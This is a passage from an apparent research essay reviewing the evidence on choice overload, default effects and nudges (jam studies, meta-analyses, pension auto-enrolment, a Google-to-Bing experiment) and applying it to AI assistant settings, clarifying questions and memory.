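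Assistants may often ask about things the user has no view on. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), language models could ask a simulated user one question before searching. The simulated user replied "unknown" to between 60% and 70% of the questions because its hidden goal didn't cover them. Questions about location failed most often, at 75% to 87%, yet they made up half of one model's questions. A real person might instead pick an answer just to move on, and the assistant would then treat it as a genuine preference.

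A well-designed question can help someone form a preference. Zheng and colleagues wrote questions in which each option had an advantage and a drawback. The hotel options were a quieter place with more character but a longer walk with the bags, and a central one on a livelier street but with traffic noise. Few participants could have had a view beforehand, since the trip was imaginary, but the question gave them enough information to decide.

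It also gives whoever writes the question some influence over the answer. If the central hotel's drawback had been its price, some people would probably have chosen differently. Li and colleagues looked for such an influence and didn't find one. People whom GPT-4 had interviewed judged the new cases much like people who had written a paragraph. But writing a paragraph also makes people think about what they want, so the study didn't show how people would have judged the cases without considering the matter first. It also compared group averages, which would hide changes in opposite directions. And there was no reason for GPT-4 to favour any particular answer, whereas there might be for a shopping assistant.

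Preferences formed this way may not last. Someone who chose the quiet hotel because the question mentioned traffic noise might not care about noise on the next trip, when the alternative is a room with a view. If the assistant stores "prefers quiet hotels", it will keep acting on a preference that the user formed in a few seconds for one choice.

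## Whether more options make people choose less

Anyone writing a clarifying question or a settings menu has to decide how many options to offer. According to the choice overload hypothesis, adding options sometimes makes people less likely to choose, or less satisfied with their choice. In standard economic theory, extra options can't do any harm, because people can ignore the ones they don't want. If choice overload affects people using AI assistants, a company that keeps adding personalities and sliders may leave more users on the default.

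### Jam, chocolate and essays

For *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 24 exotic jams and sometimes with six. Everyone who stopped got a coupon for $1 off a jar. The large display attracted 60% of passers-by, compared with 40% for the small one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one.

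In a second experiment, people chose a chocolate from either six or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those with six. Participants could then take either money or a box of chocolates for taking part, and 12% of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from six. In a third study, students with more essay topics to choose from wrote worse essays.

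In the jam study, 12% of all passers-by bought jam after the small display and about 2% after the large one. These figures include people who didn't stop, so the gap can't be explained much by the large display drawing in people who only wanted to look. A bigger problem is that the researchers swapped the displays every hour instead of assigning each shopper at random, so the two groups shopped at different times. Only about 35 people bought any jam. The researchers also chose unfamiliar flavours so that people wouldn't simply pick their favourite, which makes the result a poor guide to choices on which people already have a view.

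Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, review why a long list might put people off. The best options on it tend to be more alike, which makes them harder to compare and a choice between them harder to justify. People may also expect more from a long list and regret more of what they passed up. But people rarely compare everything. They take the first option that seems good enough, or rule out whole groups at a glance. Shops that cut their range have sometimes sold more, but in many cases sales fell or didn't change.

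### An average close to zero

By 2010, several attempts to repeat the original results had failed. Scheibehenne reran the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with twice as many people and found almost no effect (d = 0.02, compared with 0.77 in the original). A positive d means that people given the longer list chose less or were less satisfied. Greifeneder's repeat of the chocolate study also failed. The country and some small details of the procedure were different, but a designer can't count on an effect that disappears for such reasons.

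Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants, including many that had never been published. The short lists had seven options on average and the long ones 34. Most of the experiments measured either satisfaction or whether people chose anything at all. Some tested more than one condition, so there were 63 effect sizes, which the researchers modelled as

d<sub>i</sub> = D + u<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>i</sub>

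D is the average true effect, u<sub>i</sub> is how far the true effect in condition i differs from that average, and e<sub>i</sub> is sampling error. They estimated D at 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

The true effects varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If they follow a bell curve, extra options cause an overload effect of at least 0.2 in about three in ten settings and help by at least 0.2 in about a quarter. But a few extreme results account for much of this variation. Without the six highest and six lowest effects, the average was 0.001, and the share of the variation that reflected real differences between studies fell from 68% to 22%.

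The effect was clearly lower, by 0.50, when people already knew what they wanted or knew the products well, so extra options tended to help them. The length of the long list, the country, and whether the choice was real or hypothetical made no detectable difference. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no condition that reliably produced overload.

### The critique and the reply

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman published a critique in the same issue of the journal. The three researchers they criticised responded in 2011 with *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, which also summarises the objections. The critics argued that the average combined experiments that weren't comparable, because some had deliberately included conditions in which extra options should help. They also argued that it was wrong to look for conditions that always produce overload, and that the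 lack of an overall effect didn't contradict the hypothesis.

To answer the first objection, Scheibehenne and colleagues repeated the analysis without the disputed conditions:

| Conditions left out | Conditions remaining | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 0.02 |
| Prior preferences, expertise or time pressure | 56 | 0.04 |
| The above and five other disputed conditions | 51 | 0.07 |
| The researchers' own experiments | 47 | 0.03 |
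| Their own experiments, and prior preferences, expertise or time pressure | 37 | 0.14 |

None of these averages is good evidence of overload. The confidence interval for the last one, 0.14, still includes zero, but that average is also compatible with a small real effect. Scheibehenne and colleagues added that they had at first left out the conditions on prior preferences and time pressure, and included them because the journal's reviewers, one of whom was among the critics, asked them to.

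The evidence is stronger against the claim that choice overload reliably affects people without established preferences. In 58 of the 63 conditions, participants had no strong preferences or expertise, and the average effect was still close to zero. A long list is useful to people who know what they want, but a lack of strong preferences isn't enough to make it harmful.

The two sides were partly arguing about different hypotheses. An average effect near zero is strong evidence against the idea that more options generally put people off, but they could still do so in certain circumstances. Supporters of that narrower idea have to specify the circumstances in advance. Otherwise they can explain away any failed experiment, which is what Scheibehenne and colleagues meant when they warned of a "moving goalpost".

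### Four conditions

The critics later named their conditions. In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 people and concluded that four factors determine when overload occurs:

- **The set of options is complex.** The options are hard to compare, or none is clearly the best.
- **The task is difficult.** People have little time, for example.
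- **People are unsure of their preferences.** They may not know the products, or how much weight to give to each feature.
- **People have to decide on something.** Someone who is only browsing feels less pressure than someone who means to buy.

Once they took these factors into account, they found a significant overall effect. Several experiments in the earlier meta-analysis had compared an easier situation with a harder one, and their results show the kind of pattern that Chernev and colleagues had in mind:

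| Product | Easier situation | d | Harder situation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | People had first thought about their ideal chocolate | −0.36 | They hadn't | 0.72 |
| Pencils | One feature described | −0.12 | Six features described | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | Four features described | −0.28 | Nine features described | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |
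| Jelly beans | Decide whether to buy, then pick | −0.67 | Pick, then decide whether to buy | 0.22 |

In four of the five pairs, the longer list helped in the easier situation and hurt in the harder one. Averaging each pair would hide most of this difference. But the experiments were small, with only 21 people in each of the two time-pressure conditions, so the exact figures mean little.

### How both claims can be right

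*Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) starts from the observation that people prefer having some choice to having none. If a long list can be harmful, satisfaction must rise with the number of options at first and then fall. The paper treats satisfaction as the benefit of a better match minus the effort of looking through the options. Both grow with the list, but the benefit usually grows more and more slowly, while the effort keeps increasing.

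A simple case of such a model, with X options, is

satisfaction = 4√X − cX

where c is the effort that each option takes. Suppose c is 0.5 for people who know the product and 0.6 for people who don't. Satisfaction then peaks at 16 options for the first group and at about 11 for the second. An experimenter who compares six options with 24 will see satisfaction rise from 6.8 to 7.6 among those who know the product, and fall from 6.2 to 5.2 among those who don't. With equal numbers of each, the average change is only −0.1, even though the longer list made a real difference to everyone.

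Zhang and Xu looked for signs of such a peak in the published results. If its position varies between people and products, results should differ most in experiments with medium-sized lists, where a small shift in the peak changes whether more options help or harm. If more options were always better for some people and always worse for others, results couldn't differ most in the middle. Zhang and Xu found that they did, and took this as strong evidence that overload exists. The method is ingenious, but it depends on which results researchers published and which list lengths they compared, and neither was chosen at random.

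*The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports direct evidence of a peak, from a field experiment that varied how many personalised recommendations an online retailer showed to 1.6 million consumers. As the number of products increased, people became more likely to buy one, and then less likely. Because the sample was large and the purchases were real, chance or an artificial laboratory task is unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment took place in retargeting, where a shop tries to win back people who have already shown an interest, so its best number of products may not apply elsewhere. UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the study advises retailers to find their own number by testing.

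The recommendations are closer to an assistant's suggestions than the jams are, because an algorithm had already selected products to suit each person. Even this selection could be too large. However, the experiment measured purchases, and a shopper who buys nothing may have made a good decision.

### What publication bias does to each claim

Journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a dull one. In the 2010 meta-analysis, effects from journal articles were 0.27 higher than those from unpublished work, after adjusting for other differences. Effects also shrank by about 0.05 a year, as often happens when a surprising finding is published first and less striking follow-ups come later. If more null results remain unpublished, the true average is probably even lower than 0.02, so publication bias doesn't weaken the claim that choice overload is not a general rule.

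The claim about conditions is more vulnerable to error because it depends on differences between effects. Measuring such a difference as precisely as one overall effect takes about four times as many participants. The typical effect size in the meta-analysis came from about 80 people, giving it a margin of error of about ±0.44. With samples that small, a researcher who tries several possible conditions can easily find one that seems to matter, and experiments where overload appears in one condition but not another are attractive to publish.

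One way to correct for this is to look only at the statistically significant results, which should cluster well past the threshold for significance if the effect is real, but not otherwise. Zhang and Xu list a 2014 analysis of this kind, by Simonsohn and colleagues, among those that found little support for choice overload. The four conditions are still a plausible explanation of the published results, but they need to be tested in large experiments that name the condition beforehand.

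### A more sensitive test

Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2026), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that the usual experiment is bad at detecting overload. It checks whether people choose nothing, or keep the default, more often with a long list than with a short one. But a long list should make people much more likely to find something they want, so overload has to cancel all that gain before the experiment can detect it.

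They illustrate this with the jam study, where 12% of passers-by bought something from the display of six. If tastes for the different jams are independent, the share who like at least one of 24 should be

1 − 0.88<sup>24/6</sup> ≈ 40%

Suppose that 15% of shoppers had bought jam from the large display. By the usual test, this would not count as overload, because it is more than the 12% who bought from the small display. Yet most of the 40% who liked one of the jams in the large display would have left without it. The 40% is only an illustration, because it assumes that liking one jam is independent of liking another, which isn't true of real tastes.

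Dean and colleagues therefore collect choices from many short lists that are all part of the same long one. In their simplest test, consistent choosers should keep the default no more often with the long list than with any short one, because anything they prefer to the default on a short list is also on the long list.

A stricter version of the test also uses choices from the short lists to work out how people's preferences overlap. Suppose 20% of people prefer option a to the default, 20% prefer b and 20% prefer c, and that 40% choose something when any two of these are on offer. Since 40% is the sum of the two shares, nobody prefers more than one of the options to the default, so 60% should choose something when all three are on offer. If only 50% do, the result passes the usual test because 50% is more than 40%, but it fails the stricter one because 10% of people kept the default despite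 preferring one of the options.

The tests involved 1,832 people recruited online. The default was worth seven points, at 50 cents a point. Of the 12 alternatives, two were worth more than the default, one the same and nine less. Each alternative was a sum written in words, such as "three plus zero plus nine minus two", so finding its value took some work. Everyone saw the full list once, along with nine of 78 short lists that offered the default and one or two alternatives.

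People kept the default significantly less often with 15 of the short lists than with the full list, and five of those differences survived a strict correction for making 78 comparisons. With the full list, which always included a sum worth ten points, 22% of people kept the default. If people had chosen consistently, about 10% at most would have done so. Comparing averages would suggest instead that extra options made people more willing to choose, because an average of 71% kept the default with the short lists. That average is high mostly because many of the short lists had nothing better than the default.

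People also kept the default too often when they had two alternatives instead of one. If each option takes effort to evaluate, overload may therefore begin with far fewer options than the 24 or 30 that earlier researchers used.

Dean and colleagues chose this rather artificial task because they expected it to cause overload, so their result doesn't show how common overload is elsewhere. When they applied their tests to another team's data on choices between lotteries, they found no overload, possibly because the default there was obviously bad. They don't claim to know what caused the overload in their own task. People may have sensibly decided that working out 12 sums wasn't worth an extra $1.50. The data also fit a model in which people first rule out some options and then choose among the rest.

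Given their argument, an average effect near zero is still good evidence that a longer list usually won't reduce the number of people who choose something. It is weaker evidence that the extra options do no harm, because the benefit of a better match may offset the harm.

### Many decisions in a row

All of these experiments are about the number of options in one decision, while setting up an assistant usually involves several decisions. ChatGPT's seven personalities and four three-way style controls allow 567 combinations, but a user makes only five short choices and can stop after any of them.

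Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010), in *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, studied people configuring custom-made suits and cars. Everyone made the same decisions, but some began with the features that had the most options, such as a car's interior colour (56), and ended with those that had the fewest, such as the gearshift knob (four). Others went in the opposite order. People who began with the most options accepted the default more often in later decisions. Among car buyers, the order changed the average price by about €1,500.

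The options were the same for both groups, so their number alone can't explain the difference. Levav and colleagues attributed it to fatigue: choosing from long lists uses up a limited mental resource, and people with less of it left choose whatever takes the least effort. Two joint tests by many laboratories found little support for this theory, known as ego depletion. The first, in 2016, involved 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants and found an average effect of 0.04. The second, in 2021, involved 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants and found 0.06.

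Those laboratories used short tasks that require self-control, so they didn't test whether configuring a car is tiring. The order effect could also have other causes. Someone who accepts a default or two early, because 56 colours are too many to compare, may learn that the defaults are acceptable and stop looking at the alternatives. Boredom would have a similar result. The finding about order can therefore be right even if the theory behind it is wrong, but without knowing the cause, it is hard to tell whether taking a break or spreading the set-up over several days would help.

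It is safer for an assistant to ask first about the choices that are hardest to undo. An irritating personality takes a minute to change, but if a new user has to compare seven personalities before deciding when the assistant may spend money, they may accept the default on spending, the more important question.

### A settings page

The four conditions suggest that some menus are more likely to cause overload than others. ChatGPT's warmth control is easy to use because its options lie along a single scale. Choosing among seven personalities is harder, because a new user can't tell from names like "Friendly" and "Candid" how the replies will differ, and probably hasn't yet formed a preference between them. After a month of reading replies that are too chatty, the same person may know exactly what to look for, and then a longer menu should help.

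People are under more time pressure when the menu appears during set-up, before they can ask what they wanted to ask, than when they open the settings out of curiosity. People can also leave the menu without choosing, because the assistant works on its default, so it may be impossible to tell users who were overloaded by the options from those who were content with the default.

Designers can make a menu easier to choose from without shortening it. In one experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues review, more options reduced satisfaction only when the researchers hadn't sorted them into categories. The jelly bean result suggests first asking people whether they want to change how the assistant writes, and then showing them the choices. A sample reply for each personality would make the differences clearer, but seven long samples could give people too much information again.

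There is no direct evidence for any of this from assistants. Both meta-analyses are older than today's chatbots, and outsiders can't tell whether use of OpenAI's presets changed as the menu grew without usage figures from the company. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned new users a menu of three or seven personalities, then checked weeks later how many had chosen one and still liked it. To meet Dean and colleagues' standard, the experiment would also need several different short menus, because a single menu of three might leave out the personality most people want.

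### Questions about values

Value questions seem to meet more of the conditions. A user who has to weigh the climate against price and travel time has no option that is best on every count, and may never have thought about how much each one matters. Dean and colleagues' results suggest that even a second alternative could push some people back to the default if the options are hard to compare. But someone with firm convictions, such as a person who refuses to fly, gains from a list long enough to include that view. A menu cut to three moderate options would leave it out.

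A short menu with space to write something else might work both for people who already know what they want and for people who don't, because those who know have the least difficulty writing it down.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people could choose a charity from a short or a long list. In three comparisons, the longer list didn't make people less likely to choose one, with effects from −0.31 to −0.04. In a fourth, people knew they would have to justify their choice later, and the longer list did make them less likely to choose (d = 0.39). An assistant that follows each answer about values with "why?" could create the same pressure. It would learn more from the people who answered, but some people might leave the question on its default instead.

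## How strongly defaults hold, and why

Someone who leaves a default setting alone may be content with it or may dislike it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) draws on three explanations from earlier research: changing a default takes effort, people read it as a recommendation, and they judge the alternatives against it. Economists who study defaults add a fourth, inattention. A designer needs to know which explanation applies, because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

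### Four reasons to stay with a default

Effort is the most obvious reason defaults hold. To change a setting, someone has to find the menu, work out what the options mean and pick one. Putting the choice one tap away reduces that effort, and requiring paperwork increases it. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

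People can also take a default as advice, as the Word users did when they left automatic saving off because they assumed Microsoft had a good reason for the setting. In a study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, defaults had less influence on people who didn't trust whoever had set them. A company could presumably also weaken a default's influence by admitting that it chose that option because it was the cheapest to run.

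People also tend to treat the default as something they already have, so switching means giving it up. Losses usually weigh more than gains of the same size, so a user who moves from a warm personality to a brisk one may mind the lost warmth more than they enjoy the shorter replies. In one experiment, labelling a policy the status quo made it more attractive. This effect should be weaker when the default is new, or when people have tried the alternatives and so have another point of comparison.

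Inattention can keep people on a default even when switching takes little effort. Someone may want another option and know that switching takes ten seconds, but never think of it at the right moment. Making the switch easier doesn't help that person, but a reminder does. Inattention can hold back anyone, whereas effort mostly holds back people who only mildly prefer the alternative, since a strong preference would justify the trouble.

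An active choice addresses both effort and inattention, and it leaves no preselected option for people to read as advice. But it doesn't help them know what an option they have never tried would be like.

### Opting in and opting out

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. In each, one group had to opt in to something and another had to opt out of it. Making an option the default increased its uptake by d = 0.68 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. More than half of the participants were German households in a single trial of green electricity, but the average doesn't weight that trial in proportion to its size.

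The effect of defaults varied widely. In 46 comparisons it was significant and in the expected direction, and in ten it wasn't significant. In the other two, people took the option less often when it was the default. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

Defaults had more influence on decisions about buying products and services, and probably less on environmental ones. Two trained coders read a description of each study and rated how strongly each of the three mechanisms was likely to operate. The effect was 0.32 larger for each point, on a scale from 0 to 2, that they gave a default for looking like a recommendation. It was 0.31 larger where people probably saw the default as the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference.

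That last result is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter. Researchers had seldom varied how hard it was to change the default, so the analysis had little variation in effort to use. The ratings were also guesses about what participants had in mind, and the coders agreed only moderately on effort and recommendation. All these factors together left most of the variation in default effects unexplained, so someone who introduces a new default can't predict its effect from the average.

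The 27 points are also the gap between two opposite defaults, because the researchers left out comparisons with an active choice. The gap between a default and no default will usually be smaller.

### The dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how people encounter a choice that leaves all the options open. Other kinds include reminders, labels and the order of dishes on a menu. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect size of 0.43. Critics replied within months that publication bias had produced most of that effect.

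Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for missing studies in several ways and averaged the results, giving more weight to the methods that predicted the data best. The average was 0.04, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.14. It was 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.06 and 0.08.

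A third reply, *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022), plotted the published effects instead of calculating a new average. It found that in most subject areas the effects stop abruptly at about zero, while a few are very large. This pattern would be expected if researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished. About 63% of the effects were below the overall average, so even in the published record, that average overstates what a typical nudge does.

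Trials outside universities support the same conclusion. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who obtained the complete records of 126 trials by two organisations that run nudges for governments. Those nudges increased take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

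In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) doubt that any single average is useful. They looked up the studies behind the largest and smallest effects on food choices. The largest, 3.08, came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta when the staff served them bigger portions. The researcher who ran that study told them it hadn't involved a nudge. The smallest, −0.24, came from an imaginary restaurant menu with the vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The average of the two, 1.42, predicts neither. They also find an average of zero implausible, because some nudges, such as defaults for organ donation, plainly work, and few seem to backfire strongly enough to cancel them out.

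The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack challenged these corrections in *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, September 2026). They rely on models in which true effects follow a bell curve. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that researchers also found a great many negative effects and didn't publish them. Schimmack points out that the data would fit equally well if most nudges had small effects in the intended direction, a few had large ones, and hardly any backfired. The near-zero average would then be a result of assuming a bell curve. Schimmack estimates the average true effect of the positive results at 0.37 (0.14 to 0.60), using a method that includes only those results and doesn't assume a bell curve.

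A designer shouldn't expect 0.37 from a new nudge, however, because that figure averages only positive effects. Such an average is above zero whatever the overall average is. If true effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly as one of the disputed models implies, the positive half would still average 0.40. Schimmack's estimate indicates how strong nudges are when they work. How often they fail is still in dispute, because that depends on unpublished studies.

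### What is left for defaults

This dispute casts less doubt on defaults than on other nudges. Szaszi and colleagues, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues, name defaults as an exception to their doubts. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) notes that DellaVigna and Linos's comparison excluded changes to defaults, so the disappointing 1.4-point result doesn't apply to them.

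Mertens and colleagues grouped defaults with other changes to the structure of a decision, such as making an option easier to reach. When Maier and colleagues corrected the average effect for that group, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from 0.00 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. But the group mixes defaults with very different interventions, so defaults could still have a large effect if the others have small ones.

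One method of correction, which looks for gaps in the pattern of published results and fills them with estimated values, allows a rough comparison. It reduced the average for all nudges to 0.08 in Szaszi and colleagues' analysis. When Jachimowicz and colleagues applied it to defaults, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.80, because the studies that seemed to be missing had large effects. They suggest that researchers may not bother to report another success for an effect everyone expects, and Simmons and colleagues make a similar point. The method is unreliable when true effects vary this much, so 0.80 isn't a better estimate than 0.68. But the increase does suggest that the published record on defaults has a different bias from the record on other nudges.

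*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58, but from only 14 observations and with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults seem to usually have a real effect, and often a large one. None of these averages shows how long the effect lasts. Studies that followed people for months or years are better evidence for that.

### Saving for retirement

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a savings plan that employees pay part of their salary into and employers often add to. Madrian and Shea (2001) compared people hired before and after a company began to enrol new staff automatically. Employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was the default, according to Jachimowicz and colleagues' summary. The result led many employers to enrol staff automatically, and US law now requires most new plans to do so and to raise employees' contributions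 over time unless they opt out.

Choi and colleagues asked how much extra money stays in people's pensions as a result. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases, or both, between 2005 and 2011. At each firm the policy covered only new staff, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after it began with 55,937 hired in the year before.

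They calculated each employee's balance month by month, with a fixed investment return of 5% a year so that luck in the stock market wouldn't affect the comparison:

b<sub>t</sub> = 1.05<sup>1/12</sup> b<sub>t−1</sub> + c<sub>t</sub>(1 + m<sub>t</sub>v) / 12

Here b is the balance as a share of yearly salary, c is the share of salary the employee pays in, and m is what the employer adds for each dollar. The last term, v, is the share of the employer's money that the employee can keep after leaving, since many plans take some back from people who leave early. Choi and colleagues then subtracted withdrawals and calculated the steady contribution rate that would have produced the same balance.

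Automatic enrolment raised the saving rate by 0.6% of income. Automatic increases added 0.2% where enrolment was already automatic, and the two together added 0.8%. The average effect across the nine firms was 0.6%. Applying the assumptions of the early studies to the same firms gave 2.6%.

Part of the difference arises because people without the default catch up. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research overview *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows retirement-plan participation among people hired before automatic enrolment rising from about 25% in the first month to about 80% by the twentieth. Many of them had wanted to save but took time to enrol. Automatic enrolment also starts people at a low contribution rate, and those who enrol by default are slower to raise it.

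People's savings also shrink when they change jobs. Between 43% and 90% of the new staff at these firms left within five years, often before they could keep all of the employer's contributions. People cashed out 42% of their balances when they left a job.

The third reason is that many people refuse the automatic increases. An earlier study reported that 85% accepted them, but mostly measured this before the first increase was due. In 21 plans that Choi and colleagues examined, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was about 60% in a larger set of plans run by Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest the date of each increase may have been more noticeable to employees in their sample. Even with Vanguard's higher acceptance rates, the two policies together would have added only 1.1% of income.

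Nine firms are a small sample, and the people hired before and after the change differed somewhat in age and pay. The large and small estimates are still compatible, because they measure different things. A default can determine whether someone is in the plan this month but have little effect on their savings ten years later, if they would have joined eventually or if they spend the money when they leave the firm.

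Most people quickly opt out of an unusually demanding default. Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a savings plan that took 12% of income unless employees chose otherwise, in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*. A year after joining the company, 25% had not opted out. Some of them may have wanted to save that much, so the share who stayed against their wishes was probably smaller.

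### Choosing care at the end of life

*Default options in advance directives* (Halpern et al., 2013) tested defaults on people with much more at stake than savers, who might follow a default because a few percent of salary doesn't seem urgent. The researchers gave seriously ill patients one of three advance directives. One had comfort-focused care already selected, another had life-prolonging care selected, and the third left the question open. Patients could change either preselected choice.

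When comfort was the default, 77% of patients chose it, compared with 61% when there was no default. When prolonging life was the default, 43% rejected it and chose comfort. The two defaults led to results 34 points apart, but each differed from the no-default result by only 16 to 18 points. The 27-point average from opt-in and opt-out studies would therefore exaggerate the effect of replacing a default with an active choice.

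These patients had to deal with the form, so inattention is an unlikely explanation, and changing the selection took little effort. They may have read the default as medical advice, or they may have lacked a settled preference on a question that most people avoid. The default influenced them despite the high stakes, although many of those given the life-prolonging version overruled it.

### Google users who tried Bing

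The experiment that best separates the mechanisms is about search engines. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited desktop computer users in the US through Prolific and installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers 1,461 people who kept it for two months, nearly all of whom used Google at the start. The researchers randomly assigned Google users to a control group or to one of three main treatments:

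| Treatment | What the participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Chose between Google and Bing, with instructions for making the change | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switched default | Received $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then heard nothing more about it | 81% accepted; two months later, Bing still had 46% of their searches |
| Paid experience | Received a payment, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, then made an active choice | 58% accepted the $10; 33% of them chose to stay with Bing |

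Google's default mattered because it kept people from trying Bing. The first row alone doesn't show this, because almost everyone chose Google when they had to decide, but the other rows show that many of these people had never given Bing a fair trial. Of those who chose to keep Bing after being paid to use it for two weeks, 66% said in a follow-up survey that it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

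The switched default lasted longest, even though those participants had promised to keep it for only two days. They had just learned how to change the setting, so ignorance can't explain why so many left it on Bing. In the survey, 42% of those who still used Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble, and 38% said they preferred it.

Allcott and colleagues' model shows how inattention limits the effect of preferences. If φ is the share of people who never think about the setting, and S is the share of everyone else who like the alternative enough to switch, then the share of people who use the alternative is

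(1 − φ) × S

The researchers estimated φ at 0.34 and found the effort of switching negligible. With that value, if 60% of people would choose the alternative when they thought about it, only 40% would end up using it. The alternative's share could never exceed 66%, however much better it became.

Many preferences were also weak. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks gave it 31% of that group's searches. Among people offered $25, Bing's share was only 74%, so some people care a great deal which search engine they use. The same default therefore decides which engine some people use and hardly affects others.

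People on Prolific are used to doing things for money, and they may have been easier to persuade to switch than other users. They also knew their default had changed. Most people never see anyone choose a default for them, so inattention could be stronger in ordinary use. The study left out phones, where switching may be harder.

The researchers used the model to compare three remedies. A screen that made Chrome users choose a search engine would raise Bing's market share by 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise it by 39 points but leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many would keep using a search engine they liked less. Starting everyone on Bing and showing them a choice screen later, once they know what Bing is like, would reduce Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

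The result makes any low figure for active choices harder to interpret. For instance, some users who didn't use ChatGPT's old model menu may have preferred the quick model, while others may never have seen what a reasoning model could do for them.

### Which assistant settings stay on their default

A default is most likely to decide the outcome when people have weak or unformed preferences, don't notice the default, and feel the consequences late. The evidence is most direct for weak preferences. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option, not on whether anyone tells them about the nudge. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that defaults have less influence on environmental decisions because people hold firmer views on them. The refusals of automatic pension increases suggest that visibility also matters. None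 of these experiments varied how long the consequences took to arrive. Retirement is decades away for most new employees, yet many of them still caught up within two years, so delay alone doesn't make a default permanent.

No AI company appears to have published an experiment that changed an assistant's default settings for some users and followed those users for months. The conditions still allow some predictions.

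An assistant's default style should have a fairly weak hold, because every unwanted emoji reminds people that the style could be different. People who still haven't changed it after a few months are probably content or only mildly annoyed, except for those who don't know the menu exists or can't imagine what another personality would be like. Asking new users to choose a personality on the first day wouldn't much help those who can't imagine the alternatives, for the same reason that only 1.2% of Google users picked Bing. A company could instead let new users spend a few days with each of two personalities and then ask which they prefer. This would irritate people who were happy with the first one, much as an imposed search engine does, but only for a few days.

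ChatGPT's default permission for connected apps, "Allow low-risk actions", should hold more strongly. Users may notice it when they connect their email or calendar, but they will have little reason to think of it again as the agent works each day. The name also sounds like advice from someone who has assessed the risks. Months may pass before the agent does something the user would have wanted to approve, such as sending an email. The user will probably change the setting then, just as programmers seem to edit their instruction files after an agent has failed, but by then the agent may have already sent the email.

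Defaults are probably strongest on the question of whose interests the agent should consider. Many users have never thought about whether a shopping agent should give weight to how a company treats its workers, and they have little reason to start, because they don't see what the agent passed over. Effort is also a bigger obstacle here, because users have no menu and must think of the subject themselves. People with firm convictions override the default only on the subjects they think to mention. A vegetarian will say so before an agent books dinner, but may not think to say anything about how the restaurant pays its staff.

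Distrust could weaken even this default, but only if people realise that somebody set it. Someone who suspects that an AI company favours its advertisers may question a shopping recommendation but accept the assistant's tone, because they don't realise that somebody set that too.

A trial period is also less useful for values than for style. Letting an agent spend money without asking is a risky way to find out whether one likes the arrangement. Two weeks of groceries from companies with better labour practices would look much like any other two weeks' groceries, so the user would learn little. An assistant could instead show the user the basket it would buy under each instruction, with the prices and the reasons for each choice, and ask which one they want.

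## What assistants infer when users say little

An assistant can learn about a user who writes no instructions and answers no questions. Someone who plans a family holiday with ChatGPT in March may mention two small children, a tight budget and a dislike of flying. If ChatGPT still has those facts in June, it can apply them when the user asks for help planning a weekend away. This takes no effort from the user, who may not know that ChatGPT kept the facts. Some of them may also not apply to the new trip, for example if the children are staying at home.

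### How memory works

An assistant's memory is text about the user that the company's software stores and later adds to the model's input, much like custom instructions that the user didn't write. Talking to the assistant doesn't change the language model itself.

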